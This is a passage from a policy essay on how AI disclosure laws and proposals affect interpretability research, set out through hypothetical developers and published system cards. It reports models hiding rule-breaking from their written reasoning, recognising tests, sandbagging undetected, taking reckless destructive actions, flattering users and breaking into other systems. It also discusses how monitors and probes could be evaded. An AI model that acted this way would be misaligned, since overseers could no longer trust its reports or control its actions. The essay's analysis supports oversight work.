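An auditor that found such motivations 90% of the time would reduce it to about 1.1%. Birch could repeat the weaker audit, but this would help only if each attempt had an independent chance of finding the motivation. If the motivation doesn't show up in the layer that the tool reads, the tool will miss it every time.

Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read that NLAs reveal a model's "true thoughts" will treat the absence of a warning as proof that the model is safe. A disclosure law could encourage this mistake if it gave developers credit for using a method without requiring them to report how often it fails.

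False alarms matter too, especially when a company monitors ordinary use. Bazzani and Mossing's test for invented information wrongly flags about 1% of transcripts that contain none. At that rate, it would raise about two false alarms in a test set of 200 such transcripts, but about 10,000 in a million such customer conversations.

### How strong is the sceptics' case?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue broadly against trying to reverse-engineer AI models. They doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. A short explanation, they argue, would leave out unusual cases, where the dangers often lie. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists study through large-scale patterns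 rather than molecule by molecule.

They also argue that the field has produced almost nothing of lasting value. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, researchers saw a clear pattern in the sentences that activated one neuron, but the pattern vanished when they switched to another dataset. Google DeepMind spent months finding part of a circuit in its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and that part worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

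These are good reasons to distrust a claim to have explained a whole model, but a safety report can make narrower claims. Birch needs a reliable signal that a model recognised a test, not an account of everything else the model does. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons. That also involves examining a model's internals, so their argument does not rule out methods such as probes.

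Their claim that the field has produced almost nothing has been harder to defend since Anthropic began using NLAs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. NLA descriptions suggested that it had fixated on the user being a native Russian speaker. This led staff to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone, so Anthropic might have solved the problem without NLAs.

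In October 2026, Goodfire announced evidence that most neurons have one main job, which could eventually weaken the argument about complexity. Dean Ball called the announcement potentially historic, but wrote in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that interpretability is "very far from being solved".

Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes a more moderate criticism. He doubts that current research will produce a highly reliable way to check superintelligent systems, whether through interpretability or anything else. Interpretability tools make errors, and researchers usually have no correct answer to check the results against. But a sufficiently intelligent system could also get around black-box tests. He therefore wants researchers to use several imperfect methods together, and in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* he objects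 to the view that interpretability is the only right way to detect deception.

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes a problem that behavioural testing missed. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage impulsive decisions, and the problem became apparent only when users complained. The example shows that clean behavioural results can be misleading too, though it doesn't show that interpretability, which Goodfire sells, would have caught the problem.

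A developer may need to convince other people that a model is deceptive, but a commenter on Nanda's post doubted that evidence from inside the model would do so. If Birch's probe indicated deception while the model behaved perfectly, officials would have to trust a method they couldn't easily check. Birch would have a stronger case if it used the probe to choose new tests and then caught the model deceiving someone.

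### Why two laboratories changed direction

Google DeepMind had given sparse autoencoders a lower priority by March 2025. That December, its interpretability team turned to "pragmatic" work and changed how it judged progress. Researchers would choose a problem that mattered for safety, find a measurable task that resembled it, and see whether their method helped. The team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this approach had already shown more promise than its earlier attempts at reverse-engineering.

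*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that simply adjusting activations worked better than complex methods in the team's main example, Anthropic's work on test recognition. Nanda has also told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he is "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective.

Anthropic's team moved in a similar direction in December 2026. In an update on its priorities, Jack Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, so the team would concentrate on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text was proving tractable, and Anthropic was already using such tools as a basis for monitoring its models. But Lindsey did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

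The change makes interpretability better suited to safety reports, because readers can compare two developers' error rates on a well-defined task but can do little with a partial map of a model's circuits. The teams also accept that they may not be able to answer the larger question of what else a model might do.

### What could a developer truthfully report?

Suppose Birch has checked the probe it ran on its hacking tasks against other transcripts as well. It could write:

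> Our probe for test recognition flagged 80 of 200 transcripts. In a separate check, it flagged 88% of transcripts from obviously artificial tasks and 4% from realistic ones. We rewrote the 80 tasks, and the model's score rose from 30% to 45%.

Someone with access to the model and the transcripts can check every part of this. It gives the probe's error rates and shows that the rewritten tasks led to a different result. It includes no claim that Birch knows what the model believed or that the probe would work on a different model.

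Birch could also report that a tool had led its staff to faulty training data, and that the unwanted behaviour stopped after they corrected the data. Or it could report that suppressing a particular feature changed a particular answer. Both reports would include the result of an intervention, so readers wouldn't have to rely on a label or a description.

No developer could currently support this statement:

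> We inspected the model's internal reasoning and confirmed that it has no intention of deceiving its users.

A method that misses most hidden motivations can't confirm that a model has none. A developer also couldn't honestly present one line of an NLA's output as the reason for a model's action without other supporting evidence.

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Less than a month before 2027, the published evidence falls well short of that goal. The 12% to 15% success rate comes from a single motivation planted in an older model, so it doesn't measure what share of all problems Anthropic could detect. The company may also have better unpublished tools. But Lindsey works on the team responsible for the goal, and his update describes no methods close to meeting it. Amodei also said he would bet strongly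 on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or by 2035 at the latest.

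## What have developers disclosed about interpretability so far?

Anthropic regularly publishes interpretability results about its new models, and began doing so before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The results have influenced how much its staff trust their other safety tests, but there is less evidence that they have affected its decisions to release models. OpenAI publishes extensive results on what its models do and on the reasoning they write out, and now acknowledges that it needs other ways to audit them.

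### Signs of concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. To examine the model's internals, the company trained a sparse autoencoder on a single layer about two-thirds of the way through it. Researchers then used gradients to estimate which features contributed most to a particular action. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an outsider's summary of the card, the features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

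*Section 4a* of the summary reports that features for rule-breaking and concealment were regularly active while the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning gave no hint of this. The model also sometimes considered how a grader would score its work but didn't write that down.

This can help developers choose the right fix when a model misbehaves. Suppose a developer tells a model to edit one file, and the model also deletes another, but its written reasoning mentions only tidying up. Clearer wording may solve the problem if the model misunderstood the instruction, but probably won't help if the "avoiding suspicion" feature was active. In that case, staff should find out whether something in training rewarded this behaviour. The feature's label could be wrong, so they would still need to test that explanation.

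Anthropic also looked for such features during training. *Section 4b* describes an automated system that identified features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress, and periodically sampled training transcripts. A developer that finds a problem at this stage has more options than one that finds it just before release, because it can still correct the training, provided it doesn't simply teach the model to avoid activating the feature.

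For Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before its own staff could use the model in agentic tools. Interpretability researchers were on the review team, so they had some part in a decision about internal use. Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals but thought some risk remained. It is hard to tell how much the interpretability results mattered, because the reviewers also had behavioural evidence.

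Anthropic found something similar in Mythos 5 in June. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor that summarised the card, reports that on coding tasks with an easily exploited grader, the model showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes. This mostly affected how it presented its work, for instance by making it hedge more, and not the code itself.

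### How much does Claude change when it suspects a test?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in the same month as the Mythos Preview card. Fewer than 1% of transcripts in its main behavioural audit mentioned an evaluation, according to the technology site All Things How. But when researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, its deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic wrote that this needed further work, and released the model without fully resolving it.

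Researchers could not have run this experiment with only black-box access. It produced an unfavourable result, which Anthropic published even though economic models of disclosure suggest that companies may avoid looking for such results. Anthropic still went ahead with the release, which may have been reasonable because deception can remain rare even after a large relative increase.

Before publication, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment assessment for comment. The model's review noted that staff had put the assessment together under time pressure and that some questions about the model's ability to recognize tests remained open.

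By November 2026, Anthropic was scoring test recognition across its audits. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) describes the procedure used for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice or action. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

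As cheema points out, Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 audits, a rate of 1%. If it suspected a test in 430 of them and behaved perfectly in those because of that suspicion, all 10 failures came from the other 570, a rate of about 1.8%. That rate may be a better guide to ordinary use. But if the suspicion only led the model to remark that the scenario looked artificial, the 1% figure would still be sound. An experiment like the one on Opus 4.7 could help distinguish these possibilities.

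The scores also depend on the judge, which cheema takes to be an AI model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier assessment, warns that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. An independent team could check for this by scoring a sample of the transcripts, but it would need access to the internal readings.

Anthropic assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes situations as low. It acknowledged that the model's suspicion of tests made its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The company therefore also relied on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research. Readers can't easily tell whether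 Anthropic would have reached a different conclusion without the interpretability research.

### OpenAI's evidence about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a great deal of useful safety evidence without relying on interpretability for its main findings. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks of the kind its own staff set, and identified misbehaviour by judging the models' written reasoning. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

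But OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected. Flags could therefore have fallen partly because Astra was better at hiding misbehaviour.

Other results make it unlikely that this explains the whole improvement. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target in the surrounding system. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. The test measures what the model did, so Astra could not have passed just by writing more innocent-sounding reasoning, though it might have recognised that it was being tested.

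OpenAI notes that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, but still concludes that the results underline the need for ways to audit alignment "beyond examining the model's chain of thought". Interpretability is an obvious candidate. In this case, the pressure to develop it comes from a change in the models, which outsiders could see because OpenAI disclosed it.

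The card also shows a problem with counting mentions of interpretability. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong review, quotes a passage in which OpenAI says it uses "probes" to identify refusals in its biology tests. These probes might read the model's activations or only classify its answers, so a regulator that counted mentions of probes would first have to define the term.

OpenAI revised the card six days after publishing it to warn more clearly that finding no failures in a test does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere. It also removed a comparison chart to reduce confusion. Readers who saw only the first version may miss these changes.

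Google gave much less detail about Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz contrasted Google's brief overview of its tests with Anthropic's 150-page card for Opus 4.5. He complained that Google often mentioned a test without giving the results, and that Anthropic did the same in several places.

The table compares the main findings.

| Model and date | Internals examined before release? | Method | Finding | Effect on decisions |
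|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Yes | Natural language autoencoders | Unexpected replies in Russian reflected faulty training data | Led staff to the data |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes | Sparse autoencoder features and gradients | Signs of concealment absent from written reasoning | Interpretability staff joined the review before internal use |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | Yes | Suppressing test recognition | Deception rose more than in earlier models | Released with the question open |
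| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Yes | Interpretability analyses | Awareness that reckless actions were transgressive | Released; separate effect unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Yes | Investigator with interpretability tools, plus a judge | Test recognition affected a choice in 43% of audit transcripts | Released; risk judged low |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Not checked | Behaviour and written reasoning in the main alignment tests | Fewer violations, but reasoning easier for the model to control | Released with wider monitoring |
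| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Meta, xAI and Chinese models | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

### Before and after January 2026

Some of Anthropic's most extensive reporting on model internals dates from September 2025, when its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 devoted 26 pages, about 18% of the document, to white-box evaluations. A year later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which is more than 200 pages long, had a section of about four pages on white-box analyses.

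The section could be shorter even if Anthropic did just as much interpretability work, because explaining a new method takes more space than reporting that the company used it again, and the later card may discuss internal evidence in other sections. Still, the page counts are not evidence that SB 53 led to longer reports on interpretability.

The Opus cards published just before and just after the law took effect are also similar. Anthropic's summaries of both cards list sabotage capability and evaluation awareness among the subjects of the alignment assessment. The Opus 4.5 summary, from November 2025, also lists sycophancy, and the Opus 4.6 summary, from February 2026, also lists reward hacking. Anthropic did use a new method, natural language autoencoders, in its audit of Opus 4.6, but it released that model only weeks after the law took effect, and researchers probably needed longer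 than that to develop the method.

The law's influence is easier to see in compliance documents. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how it meets its obligations under SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Under it, the company also engages outside evaluators, whose findings inform its release decisions. In May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed that state's bill, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which Crowell & Moring describe as expressly designed to align with the California, New York and Illinois laws. Both companies already had voluntary safety frameworks, so these documents are evidence that the laws changed how companies organise and present their safety work, but not that the laws led to new research.

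Any of several other changes in 2026 could lead a company to examine its models' internals more closely, even if no law required it to publish anything. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, and investigations followed. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and new models were getting better at recognising tests.

AI has no comparison group as good as the European twins in the patent study. The state laws cover nearly every major developer, and companies too small for the heaviest duties usually also have smaller models and fewer researchers.

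A researcher could instead compare research topics within the same company. If disclosure were driving the work, tests for the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers might grow faster than tests for other problems, such as flattery. This comparison would also be imperfect, because a probe that detects whether a model recognizes it is being tested can help with both kinds of test.

### How much do safety frameworks commit companies to?

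SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so its effect depends partly on what those frameworks promise. In December 2025, just before the law took effect, researchers at SaferAI scored 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

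A company that adopted the best commitment on each criterion from any of the 12 frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. This is encouraging for Amodei's race to the top, because companies could improve by copying one another, but the possible gain varies by subject. In governance, which includes internal audits and clear responsibility for decisions, the best available commitments would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. In risk analysis and evaluation, they would score only 39%, compared with a median of 17%.

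The SaferAI researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, but that risk analysis for advanced AI may need methods that do not exist yet. Interpretability mostly belongs to risk analysis. Alder, the hypothetical developer that relies on behavioural tests, could copy another company's rule that a risk officer must approve each release, but not a reliable test for deception if nobody had one.

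The frameworks are especially weak on reducing the risk of losing control of a model. Companies typically describe open research directions instead of specifying safeguards. A sentence such as "we are exploring interpretability methods" might accurately describe useful research, but California would find it very hard to show that a company had violated it. Companies also use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development.

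The researchers conclude that the frameworks are more useful for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account. The study's scores measure whether a company has written down a commitment, not whether or how well it keeps it. Alder could score higher than Birch, the hypothetical developer with the probe, by promising more internal audits, even if Birch had a much better interpretability team. Companies have had almost a year to revise the frameworks since the study, so the scores are a baseline from before SB 53 and don't measure what the law achieved.

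### When outsiders checked Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up the company's research show what an outside check can add to a published report. The estimates do not concern interpretability, but they are similarly difficult to verify because Anthropic holds most of the evidence.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of its research and development. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model's effect on this pace was in line with current trends, and that tests by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had produced consistent findings. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI.

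In early November, METR published a new estimate based on Anthropic's internal data. Mowshowitz reports the estimate in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* as about 1.9 times the earlier pace, and possibly as much as 3 times. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* and concluded that it had understated the acceleration.

A few days after METR's estimate, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and said it believed that internal use of the model did not double the pace of progress. Mowshowitz objected that the data could not support this. The central estimate was 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 repeated fits gave 2 or more. The day after the release, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

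Anthropic's published reports were more reassuring than METR's later assessment. METR could challenge them because it had seen internal data that was not in the system cards. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on much of it.

The disagreement could matter under SB 53, because the Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how Anthropic will comply with that law. Mowshowitz argues that the framework required Anthropic to treat Mythos 5.2 as having reached the threshold. California could in principle ask whether the company had followed its own rules. An estimate slightly below 2 gives Anthropic a reasonable defence, but it is not strong evidence that the true figure is below 2.

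An outside evaluator would need even closer access to check an interpretability claim. METR can compare a claim about faster progress with the test scores of successive models, but METR would need both the probe and the model's activations to check whether Birch's probe found signs of deception. If Birch supplied only its conclusion, METR could do little more than ask how Birch reached it.

### The first months of SB 53

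In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said it was too soon to judge its effectiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He predicted that California might eventually return to the third-party audits it had left out of the law.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment on carrying out SB 53, calls the law a critical first step. It says California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

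They also treat the level of detail in safety frameworks as a choice that California must make as it implements the law. For interpretability, that choice could matter as much as the wording of the statute. If Birch promises "appropriate internal analysis" in its framework, almost anything will satisfy that promise. If Birch instead names a probe, the tests it will run the probe on and the error rate it will accept, an official can check whether it kept its promise. The framework would then need to allow Birch to replace the probe when a better one appeared.

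Several contributors to the report have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. One author now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential reports, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. They know the subject well, but these connections are relevant when judging the report's support for the present approach.

In September 2026 the news outlet CNA explained that, under federal law, a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may also have no clear duty to tell the public if there is no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors. Interpretability is likely to produce this kind of finding, because researchers use it to look for problems before anyone is hurt.

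The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* aimed to assess how transparent and verifiable the documents were, not to test the models. Such comparisons could give companies a reason to report their methods more clearly, though that is a smaller change than expanding a research team.

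Nanda at Google DeepMind and Lindsey at Anthropic gave mainly technical reasons for changing their teams' plans. A disclosure law may have made some of this work easier to justify inside a company, but these researchers already had good reasons to do it. This section does not draw on California's enforcement record under SB 53 or companies' statements about interpretability hiring and budgets.

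## Which proposed rules would give developers more reason to do the research?

Under current American laws, Alder, the hypothetical developer that relies on behavioural tests, can leave its models' activations unexamined and never mention it. Most proposals for stronger rules would still allow this, but some would make it more awkward or more expensive. Others would have the government fund interpretability research directly.

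### A duty to explain

Under Amodei's 2025 disclosure proposal, a company that didn't use interpretability would have had little to publish. A stricter rule would make that company explain why it didn't use it. British listed companies face a similar duty, which regulators call "comply or explain", to follow the country's corporate governance code or explain why they haven't.

Anyone could read the explanation, and an official would only have to check that it existed and wasn't misleading. The rule would work mainly through embarrassment. In the earlier example of a disclosure duty, auditing left Alder 2 worse off, so Alder would audit if admitting that it hadn't would cost it more than 2 in lost sales.

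But Alder could excuse itself by writing, truthfully, that current interpretability methods miss most hidden motivations, and it could reuse that sentence for years. It could also run a trivial probe and say that it had complied. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, a 2023 submission to a US government agency, says governments should be wary of "explanations" that give no real and measurable insight into a model.

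A narrower question would be harder to evade. The law could require a company to explain how it knows that its model did not recognise a safety test. Alder might answer with a probe, with more realistic scenarios, or by comparing the model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use. The requirement wouldn't specify a technique that could go out of date, and a company couldn't satisfy it by saying that the methods aren't good enough. It would probably increase the use of existing probes before it led to new research.

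### Reports on a schedule

California and the EU tie most of their reporting on models to a release, which is a bad time to ask for careful research. The company wants to launch, so staff have to finish the required work even if they don't have time to do it well. Interpretability is likely to suffer more than other work, because running a fixed set of hacking tasks takes a predictable amount of time, while an attempt to trace a circuit may fail altogether. A sensible manager on a deadline would therefore rerun last year's probe instead of attempting new research.

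The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a June 2026 proposal aimed mainly at the US federal government, suggests a risk report at least every six months. The report would cover every model the developer offers to customers and any substantially riskier model it uses only internally. In the earlier example, reporting on six releases a year took 54 person-weeks away from research at Birch, the hypothetical developer with the probe. Two reports a year, with the same work on each, would take 18. The actual reduction would be smaller, because Anthropic also wants a system card for any release that is materially more capable than earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards.

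The drawback is that staff could use a dangerous model for months before a report covered it. The previous report is still a fair guide if the new model resembles the last one, but that is less likely when progress is fast. If Anthropic's models are improving at about 1.9 times their earlier pace, as METR estimated, six months now brings as much progress as 11 months did before. Anthropic accepts that it may have to report more often if progress accelerates.

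Amodei has since proposed earlier assessments. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese account of his November plan, reports that he wants one when a company begins training a new frontier model, another when its staff begin to use it, and a third at release. This would catch dangers sooner, but it would also give staff two more deadlines to rush to meet. When training begins, there is no finished model to examine, so interpretability researchers could contribute only what they had learned from the previous model.

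### Risk reports or safety cases?

Lawmakers would also have to decide what a report must establish. A safety case has to conclude that the model is safe enough, so a gap in the evidence can make it fail. In a risk report, a developer can treat the same gap as one more source of uncertainty.

Suppose Birch can't tell whether its model behaved well only because it recognised the tests. To complete a safety case, Birch would have to find out, or show that the model could do little damage even if it tried. In a risk report, Birch could admit that its estimate was uncertain and release the model anyway. Safety cases should therefore create more demand for interpretability, if someone has the power to reject a weak one. Without such a reviewer, the company would probably decide to release the model and then write a safety case to justify it.

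The case for risk reports is that companies can write them honestly today. If a law required companies to rule out hidden aims in their models, they would be tempted to overstate their evidence.

Anthropic's proposal is meant to make risk reports harder to fudge. Someone who reads only the public version should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar view of the risk to someone who reads the unredacted one. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version, then publish a review of its rigour, its redactions and any important claims the evaluator disputes. Birch would then have a good reason to measure its probe's error rate, because the evaluator could publicly point out that it hadn't.

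### Models that work inside the company

SB 53 already requires large developers to send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, but largely lets them decide the details. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* lists questions about the models that a company uses for sensitive work, such as writing training code or evaluating other models. Two of the questions are close to the subject of interpretability. One is about which safeguards the company uses, and includes probes as an example of a monitoring technique. The other is about how the models score on tests of whether they recognise when they are being evaluated and whether people can monitor their written reasoning.

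A company could answer both questions without examining any activations. It could name a filter that reads outputs, and measure test recognition by asking the model whether it is being tested. Still, a company with a good internal monitor would have somewhere to report it, and a regulator could compare its answer with other companies' answers.

Outside scrutiny has already improved these safeguards. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers found weaknesses in filters that Anthropic and OpenAI had let them examine, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards. Although this was security testing rather than interpretability research, similar testing could also improve a probe that monitors agents.

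A published description of such a probe could help a misaligned model evade it, if the description ended up in the model's training data or search results. Giving the details only to regulators and trusted outsiders, as the paper recommends, would protect the probe, but other researchers would learn little.

Related proposals cover the use of AI to build new AI. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would let federal evaluators request companies' own figures on AI-driven development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says these would include estimates of how much work AI completes without human review, and the methods used to make them.

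Developers don't need interpretability to produce such a figure, but it may raise a question that interpretability could help answer. Suppose Birch reported that 40% of the changes its models made to its training code had not been reviewed by a person. An official might ask how Birch knew that none of those changes was sabotage. Birch could have staff review more of the code, restrict what the models may change, or monitor the models' activations for signs of sabotage. As models write more code, human review becomes more expensive and monitoring activations looks like a better investment.

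Companies would object that the figures reveal their research strategy. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* adds that news of a large shift of computing power towards internal use could push competitors to automate their own research faster. It suggests publishing only broad or normalised figures.

### Auditors who can look inside

All of these reporting rules let the developer decide whether to run a probe. An auditor with white-box access could run one without waiting for the developer. If the auditor found that Alder's model had recognised 80 of its 200 hacking tasks, Alder would have gained nothing by not checking, and would have been better off finding out first, while it still had time to rewrite the tasks. White-box audits are therefore the most direct remedy when a disclosure duty discourages testing.

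None of the main American proposals clearly gives evaluators access to a model's activations or gradients. Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator would receive unredacted reports, access to the company's most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. The section on developers' duties doesn't mention interpretability, activations or gradients. But the framework lists insufficient "time and/or access" for a high-integrity evaluation as a violation that could lead a government agency to act. An evaluator who needed the activations and couldn't get them could cite that wording, which is firmer than anything in Illinois's audit duty.

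Amodei now wants embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, which might let them see more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators and that a White House accord encouraged similar steps across the industry. But employees have different levels of access. An interpretability researcher can read a model's activations, while someone in sales presumably can't. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has started to confine work on its most sensitive models to computing clusters with strict limits on access. A law would have to specify that evaluators can use the same tools as the company's interpretability team.

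Security is the main objection to giving auditors more access. In 2023 Anthropic advised that audits should require only the minimum information needed to check a system, because exposing more could help hostile states or speed up the race between developers. Auditors could work on the company's premises and run their tests without copying anything, but the company would have to build a secure system and pay staff to support it. Few people outside the large developers know how to do the work, and with today's tools an audit that found no problems would still be weak evidence of safety.

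Frontier developers may hire external safety auditors before the law requires them to. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given them until 31 December 2026 to do so. Whether the audits lead to interpretability work will depend on what the companies let the auditors examine.

### Anthropic's proposal for binding tests

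Access matters more when a bad result can stop a release. Amodei proposed such a rule in a June 2026 essay. Anthropic's framework, published with the essay, would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

These companies would have to test for danger in four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to start bringing in an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. Interpretability should be most useful for loss of control, where behavioural tests are hardest to trust.

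The strength of the incentive depends on whether developers must show that a model is safe or someone else must show that it is dangerous. In aviation, which Amodei uses as a comparison, the manufacturer must show that a design is safe before the regulator approves it. Anthropic sets out a range of options for blocking AI models, and in the one it describes most fully, an agency could act if an assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. If the evaluator reported that it could not tell whether Birch's model was deceiving it, that would not be a finding of significant risk, so Birch could release the model unless the evaluator had lacked time or access. If Birch instead had to show that its tests would have detected deception, it would need better methods before release. That requirement would give developers far more reason to do interpretability research, but with today's methods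 it might amount to a ban.

Anthropic wants to keep the agency's power narrow because it worries about political favouritism and overbroad regulation. One of its suggested safeguards would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If the agency could block a model because it didn't understand the model well enough, it could block almost any model it disliked.

The framework also relies on institutions that barely exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a similar criticism of a proposal that OpenAI had published eight days earlier, saying that policymakers would have to create much of what it needs, including the bodies that assess the models. Under OpenAI's proposal, evaluators could not block a release, whereas Anthropic would let the government do so. Anthropic concedes that mature independent evaluation does not yet exist and suggests building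 it with public or pooled funding. It also worries that companies would look for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

Amodei's November plan would make companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. According to Mynavi News, the wait is meant to give human researchers time to study the new model, and a regulator could extend it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, during which staff may use the model for safety and security research once they have confirmed that it is safe for internal use. This might help interpretability more than any of his other suggestions. Researchers would get time with the model, and if the regulator extended the wait whenever it saw an unexplained warning sign, a company that could explain its findings quickly would save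 weeks.

Critics want stronger measures. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Such a ban could reduce the danger without anyone having to understand the models.

### The bills in Congress

Three major bills on frontier AI were under consideration in early December 2026. According to a comparison by Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The comparison does not cover interpretability.

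The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July. In the original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the rules for safety frameworks follow California's closely and mention no part of a model's internals except its weights, as something to secure. The more promising part concerns the private organisations that would check the largest companies, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. To get a licence, such an organisation would have to explain its methods and how it would keep them up to date. It could lose the licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. It could also lose it if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

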